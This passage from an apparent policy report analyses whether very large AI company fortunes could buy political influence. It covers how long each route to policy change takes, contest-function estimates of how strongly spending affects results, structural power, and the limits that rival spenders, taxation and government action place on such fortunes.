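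Hashim and Irwin expect Leading the Future's remaining donors to return in 2028 with a more partisan plan. That would avoid some of the quarrels that drove Conway away, but it would also leave the industry dependent on one party. Democrats will control congressional investigations from January, and one of their senators, Ed Markey of Massachusetts, has joked about how many subpoenas technology executives will receive.

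## How speed and scale change what a large AI fortune could buy

Apart from purchases of media companies, the political spending described so far ran to hundreds of millions of dollars at most, and much of it took more than a year to affect policy. The owners of a company with a large AI lead might have hundreds of billions to spend but very little time. Whether they could buy much more influence than earlier spenders depends on how much extra money can shorten the delay, and on whether more spending keeps adding influence at budgets nobody has tried.

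### How long each route has taken

The table shows successes from each route. Elapsed time is measured from the first large payment, except that Musk's is measured from his endorsement of Trump, and the RAISE Act's from when New York's legislature passed the bill, because companies were lobbying before then.

| Route | Case | First measurable effect | Change in policy | Slowest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
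| Alliance with a leader | Musk and Trump | 4 months | 7 months | Waiting for the election and inauguration |
| Lobbying | Changes to the RAISE Act | 6 months | 6 months | Negotiating with the governor |
| Ballot measure | Proposition 22 | 1 year | Just over 1 year | Waiting for the vote |
| Election spending | Fairshake and the Genius Act | Weeks, if it helped to defeat Porter | 17 months | Waiting for a new Congress to act |
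| Policy institute | CSET and chip export controls | 2 years | Under 4 years | Getting staff into government |
| News outlet | Fox News | 4 years | Over 4 years | Building an audience |
| Legal movement | Federalist Society and *Roe v. Wade* | 7 years | 40 years | Careers and court vacancies |

In all these cases, the spenders could raise and spend money much faster than it could take effect and reach policy, so those last two parts make up most of the conversion lag. The main exception is a founder who has to wait for a stock market listing, since raising the cash could then take as long as Fairshake's whole campaign.

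A bigger budget does little to shorten these delays unless it buys something that already works, such as an outlet with an audience, or is spent on influencing someone already in office. The table also makes spending look more effective than it is, because it includes only efforts that succeeded. It leaves out Meg Whitman and Al Jazeera, who also spent heavily but would not have succeeded with more time.

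Factories and power stations are often slower. The chipmaker TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Two nuclear reactors in Georgia each took about ten years to build. Data centres can be much quicker. xAI says it built its first one in Memphis in 122 days by using an empty factory and bringing in gas turbines. All but the last two routes in the table changed policy in less time than TSMC needed for its factory.

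### A formula for spending contests

Economists often describe a contest between two spenders with a formula that Gordon Tullock, who also asked why there was so little money in politics, used in 1980:

*p* = *x*^*r* / (*x*^*r* + *y*^*r*)

Here *x* and *y* are the two sides' spending, *p* is the first side's chance of winning, and *r* measures how strongly spending affects the result. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya interpret a low *r* as a noisy contest. When *r* is zero, the result is a lottery that spending can't affect, and as *r* rises, the bigger spender becomes almost certain to win. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with *r* above 1 "rich-rewarding" and those with *r* below 1 "poor-rewarding".

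Suppose a company outspends its rival by 10 to 1. If *r* is 0.1, it has a 56% chance of winning, and outspending the rival by 100 to 1 raises that to only 61%. If *r* is 0.5, its chances are 76% and 91%. The formula depends only on the ratio of spending, so $10 billion against $1 billion gives the same odds as $10 million against $1 million. A larger fortune therefore helps a company only if its rival's spending doesn't grow as fast.

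The election studies allow a rough estimate of *r*. If a House race would be even at equal spending, and chance events typically move a candidate's vote share by four points, then *r* is about 0.45 times *b*, which measures how strongly votes respond to money in the earlier campaign spending formula. For lobbying, Kang found that a lone supporter's effect grows with spending raised to the power 0.29. This exponent plays much the same role as *r* when the supporter starts with little chance of success.

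The amount donors spend is another clue to the value of *r*. If two equally matched sides each value winning at *V*, the formula implies that each does best by spending *rV*/4. If winning a fight over a law were worth $10 billion to each side and each spent $100 million, *r* would be 0.04.

| Evidence | Implied *r* | Chance of winning at 10 to 1 | Chance at 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors in the $10 billion example | 0.04 | 52% | 55% |
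| Kang's energy lobbying | 0.29 | 66% | 79% |
| Levitt's House races | 0.35 | 69% | 83% |
| Stratmann's House races | 1.4 | 96% | Over 99% |
| Gerber's Senate races | 2.6 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The estimates differ greatly, and the two highest can't be right at such extreme spending ratios. Gerber's figures imply that outspending an opponent by 100 to 1 would add about 27 points to a candidate's vote share. Pacific Gas and Electric lost its 2010 ballot measure despite outspending its opponents by about 460 to 1.

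The lowest estimate has a different problem. Donors may spend less than would be profitable for them as a group because each hopes the others will contribute. *Competition and Free-Riding in Electoral Campaigns with Outside Spending* (Kenkel and Meisels, 2023) fits a contest model to 2,276 House races from 2004 to 2020 and finds that when one group spends more, its allies almost always have less reason to spend. One very rich donor, who doesn't need allies, would avoid this problem.

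Few contests start even, so economists often multiply one side's term in the formula by a number that represents its head start. In Kenkel and Meisels's model, a Democratic incumbent's odds of winning are about 32 times those of a Democrat competing for an open seat in a district with the same ideology. If *r* were 0.5, an opponent would have to outspend that incumbent by about 1,000 to 1 to cancel the advantage. Incumbents also tend to be good candidates for their districts, so incumbency itself probably accounts for only part of the advantage. Kenkel and Meisels could not estimate the effect of spending precisely, and their results are compatible with both almost no effect and a large one.

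### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two sides' spending. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1989 that it could depend on the difference instead. Suppose each version gives a 76% chance to a side that spends $10 million against $1 million. If both sides spend ten times as much, the ratio version still gives 76%, but the difference version gives more than 99.9%. Jia and colleagues report that the most common contest formulas are hard to tell apart using real data. Formulas that fit past campaigns about equally well could therefore give very different predictions for a much larger one.

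The formula also treats the government as a prize, though the government usually competes too. *Inside the West Wing* (Langtry 2022) models a government with limited political capital facing many interest groups. If the government can't make deals, it spreads its capital across every dispute. With a quarter of the capital it would need to win them all, it has a 50% chance of winning each one. If it can make deals, it gives way to some groups in return for resources, which it uses to ensure it beats the rest.

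Langtry's example is President Obama's health care law. The drug industry agreed to contribute $80 billion towards wider insurance coverage and was willing to spend up to $150 million on advertisements for the law. In return, the administration dropped a plan to allow imports of cheaper medicines. A very rich AI company could be an attractive partner in such a deal. But in Langtry's model, the government first makes the concessions that do the least harm, so a company would buy a tax break more easily than freedom from safety rules. A government that cared mostly about its own survival might make different concessions.

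The formula also doesn't cover changes to a bill's contents, a possible effect of lobbying that Kang leaves to future research in *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment*. Spending can also backfire, as it did for Leading the Future in New York, but under the formula an extra dollar always helps at least a little.

### Why the past may be a poor guide

Even a weak effect could be valuable to a donor who can pay for it many times over. Suppose a donor puts $2 billion into each of 20 House races that would otherwise be even, with each side spending $20 million. The donor can expect to win about 12 of the races instead of 10 if *r* is 0.1, and about 18 if *r* is 0.5. Two extra seats could decide a closely divided House, and eight would give a party a comfortable margin. The donor would spend $40 billion in total, about eight weeks of profit for Nvidia at its recent rate. No study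 of past elections includes spending on anything like this scale.

AI systems could also do work that political organisations now have to recruit people to do. A company with enough computing power could run far more AI workers than the Koch network's 1,200 staff. There are already signs of this. Barnett mentions an AI company that apparently funded an AI-generated news site focused on discrediting critics.

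The gain would be smaller for work that depends on trust. A legislator may accept a good amendment without caring who drafted it, but a county party chair who has known a candidate for twenty years can vouch for the candidate in a way a new AI agent can't. AI systems would therefore help most with the parts of politics that a rich company can already buy fairly easily, at least until people trust these systems more.

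Most research also examines one kind of spending at a time. Musk had a super PAC, a social media platform and a government role within a few months of one another, and a study of advertising alone would not capture their combined effect.

A bill needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president. If it has a 50% chance at each stage and the stages are independent, it has a 12.5% chance of becoming law. If spending raised the chance at each stage to 76%, the bill's overall chance would rise to 44%. The real gain would probably be smaller because the stages are closely related, since one party may control all of them. The calculation also ignores possible overlap between different kinds of spending, which may reach the same few legislators and win the same votes.

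### Influence that needs no spending

A company can influence a government without spending anything on politics if the government depends on its investment. The political scientist Charles Lindblom made this argument in *Politics and Markets* (1977). Private companies decide where to build and whom to employ, and a fall in their investment can damage the whole economy, so a politician who wants jobs and growth has to consider how they will react. The New York Review of Books credits Lindblom with showing that business is not just one more interest group, like a union or a church.

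Political scientists call this structural power, and it doesn't require a threat or even a conversation. Farrelly (2007) explains in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, a summary of a later article, that many reforms automatically bring unemployment or a sluggish economy as a punishment. Officials who expect this may drop a reform before any lobbyist hears of it. The conversion lag can then be close to zero, because the company has influence as soon as officials worry about losing its investment.

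Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* uses Tesla's factory in the German state of Brandenburg as an example. The state let Tesla start building under provisional permits before giving final environmental approval. In 2024 local residents voted against an expansion in a non-binding ballot, and three months later the council approved a smaller version.

AI companies may already have some structural power. California's and New York's governors both worried about driving the industry away when they considered AI safety bills. According to Briefly's *Insiders afraid the government will nationalize the AI industry*, an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed about 38% of US economic growth in 2025 to AI. Much of this was spending on data centres and equipment, but some of the equipment was imported, so an end to the spending might hurt the US economy less than that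 figure suggests.

Governments also depend on the technology. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts federal spending on nondefence AI research at about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025 and private US investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024. The two figures measure different things, but a government that does so little of the work itself will struggle to replace a company that does a lot of it. oiip's *Infrastructural Capture* argues that the US government now carries out some core functions through privately owned digital systems, which affect what officials can know and do.

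Lindblom's theory does not easily explain why companies so often lose. Culpepper (2015), in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era*, describes this as a weakness of earlier research on the subject. The data centre votes of 2026 are a recent example of such losses. A finished data centre employs few people for its size, so a town that turns one away gives up less than a town that turns away a car factory. A data centre is also hard to move once built, so a company's threat to leave is less convincing.

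Structural power also depends on why others rely on a company or investor and whether they can replace it. A town can often find another investor, and the Pentagon had other AI suppliers when it fell out with Anthropic. If a developer's structural power comes from its AI lead, the founder can't keep that power by selling shares and holding the cash.

### What would still limit a very large fortune

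The $2 billion House campaign would have trouble finding enough to buy. In a race with 300,000 voters, it could spend more than $6,000 on each voter, enough for 6,000 letters apiece. Television stations have a fixed number of minutes to sell, so much of the extra money would go toward higher ad prices. Paying people for their votes is illegal. AI could make messages almost free, but voters would still have limited time and patience for reading them.

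A spender could avoid some of this congestion by using the money differently. Langtry counts moving a factory to a legislator's district as a form of lobbying, and a company could spend $10 billion on that more easily than on advertisements. The money would also buy something useful to the business. But only a few projects can go to any one district, and legislators who don't get one may resent it.

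Rival fortunes are probably a stronger limit. In *Theory and Evidence on Buying Political Influence*, Cox (2021) estimated a contest model of House elections from 2010 to 2016. Its central estimate is that an extra $1 million of advertising by one candidate would turn an even race into a win of about 56% to 44%, but the interval ranges from no change to a win of about 59% to 41%. Super PACs as a whole had no significant effect on vote shares, largely because opposing super PACs often matched each other. In *The price of a vote*, Melo, Reis and colleagues (2017) also argue that competition between candidates makes campaign money an inefficient way to win votes.

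Cox found a similar pattern in federal contracting, where lobbying raised total spending by about $8.8 billion a year, or 3.2%, but did little to change each company's share. AI companies might likewise get a good return on lobbying for things they all want, such as bigger government purchases of AI, and a poor one where they disagree.

This protection depends on how AI income is distributed. If several developers grow rich together and want different policies, their spending ratio may stay close to what it is now, however large the sums become. If one developer earns far more than the others, or if they all want the same policies, their opponents may not have enough money to compete. Other rich people and industries would have a reason to try, because the prize would be more valuable to everyone.

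A state can also reduce the fortune itself. If a company made $1 trillion a year in profit, each extra percentage point of tax would cost it $10 billion, almost as much as all political advertising in the 2026 cycle. Governments can move quickly when profits are large and unpopular. In May 2022 Britain's government announced a 25% surcharge on oil and gas producers' profits, and Parliament passed it seven weeks later. Congress is usually slower, but Trump's threat to SpaceX's contracts shows how quickly a president can frighten a company's investors.

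Officials can also divide an industry. According to emLab's summary, Meng and Rode's study of lobbying on the 2009 climate bill suggests that the government could have improved the bill's chances of passing by giving free pollution permits to carefully chosen companies. A government that wanted strict AI rules could similarly offer contracts or computing power to developers who accepted those rules.

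In an extreme case, a government might take control of an AI company. Briefly reports that Palantir's chief executive has warned of government seizure, and that Sam Altman has said it might be better if the government ran the project to build human-level AI. A takeover would give the state the fortune's main source of income, but the public might not be any safer, since whoever led the government would control the technology.

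### Can lobbying outrun regulation?

These limits are useful only if governments act before a company becomes too powerful to restrain. One informal simulation suggests that they probably won't. The leading AI companies in the simulation gain power as their systems improve and replace workers. The public recognises the problem about 1.5 years after unemployment becomes visible, and policy follows about 2.5 years later. Meanwhile, lobbying grows with the companies' power and weakens both new laws and the enforcement of old ones.

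The simulation multiplies the strength of policy by the share that lobbying has not neutralised. If a law has 80% of its intended strength but the companies have neutralised 90% of it, 8% remains. In the simulation's main scenario, the opportunity to intervene closes in about 2027. The companies reach 60% of economic power in about 2031, 2038 or 2041, depending on how fast AI replaces workers. By then, the remaining strength of policy is below 8% in every case.

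Multiplying the two makes sense, since a law does little if nobody enforces it. For example, the Federal Election Commission could not act on complaints for most of the 2026 campaign. But several of the numbers are doubtful. The simulation bases its growth in lobbying partly on OpenAI, whose lobbying spending rose sevenfold between 2023 and 2024. Another sevenfold increase would have brought it to about $12 million in 2025, but the company reported roughly $3 million.

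The delays are also uncertain. The simulation's historical examples took longer than 2.5 years. The European Union's data protection law took four years, and the Sherman Act, the first US antitrust law, took six. Congress can act faster in a crisis, as it did when it passed a major reform of financial regulation 22 months after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008. Lawmakers have also acted on concern about AI before any mass unemployment. California passed a mild AI safety law less than three years after ChatGPT's release.

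A much simpler version shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose that AI companies have 5% of economic power when job losses become visible, that their share doubles every year, and that a law arrives four years later. Suppose also that the percentage of the law they neutralise is 1.5 times their share of power, up to 95%. These numbers are invented, and each later row of the table changes one of them. The last row uses Kang's exponent for lobbying, so 16 times the power brings only 2.2 times the capture.

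| Assumption | Companies' share when the law arrives | Share of the law neutralised | Force remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80% | 95% | 5% |
| Power doubles every two years | 20% | 30% | 70% |
| Law arrives after two years | 20% | 30% | 70% |
| Lobbying has diminishing returns | 80% | 17% | 83% |

Any one of these changes removes the conclusion that policy will have almost no force. The original simulation also treats AI companies as roughly one group and assumes that lobbying provokes no opposition. Anthropic's support for Public First contradicts both assumptions.

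The simulation's pessimistic conclusion also rests on the argument that workers may lose the power to strike. In earlier fights against powerful companies, people could strike while they organised. If AI replaces their labour, the same events that alert them to the problem may take that power away. They could still vote, though, and voters can change laws even without much economic power.

Even if lobbying has diminishing returns, the law could still come too late. In the last row, the law keeps most of its force, but the companies already have 80% of economic power when it arrives and may be able to resist it without lobbying. In the two rows where power grows more slowly or the law comes sooner, they have only 20% when it arrives. The simulation's conclusion therefore depends more on how fast AI companies gain economic power relative to how fast governments respond than on how much the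 companies spend on politics.
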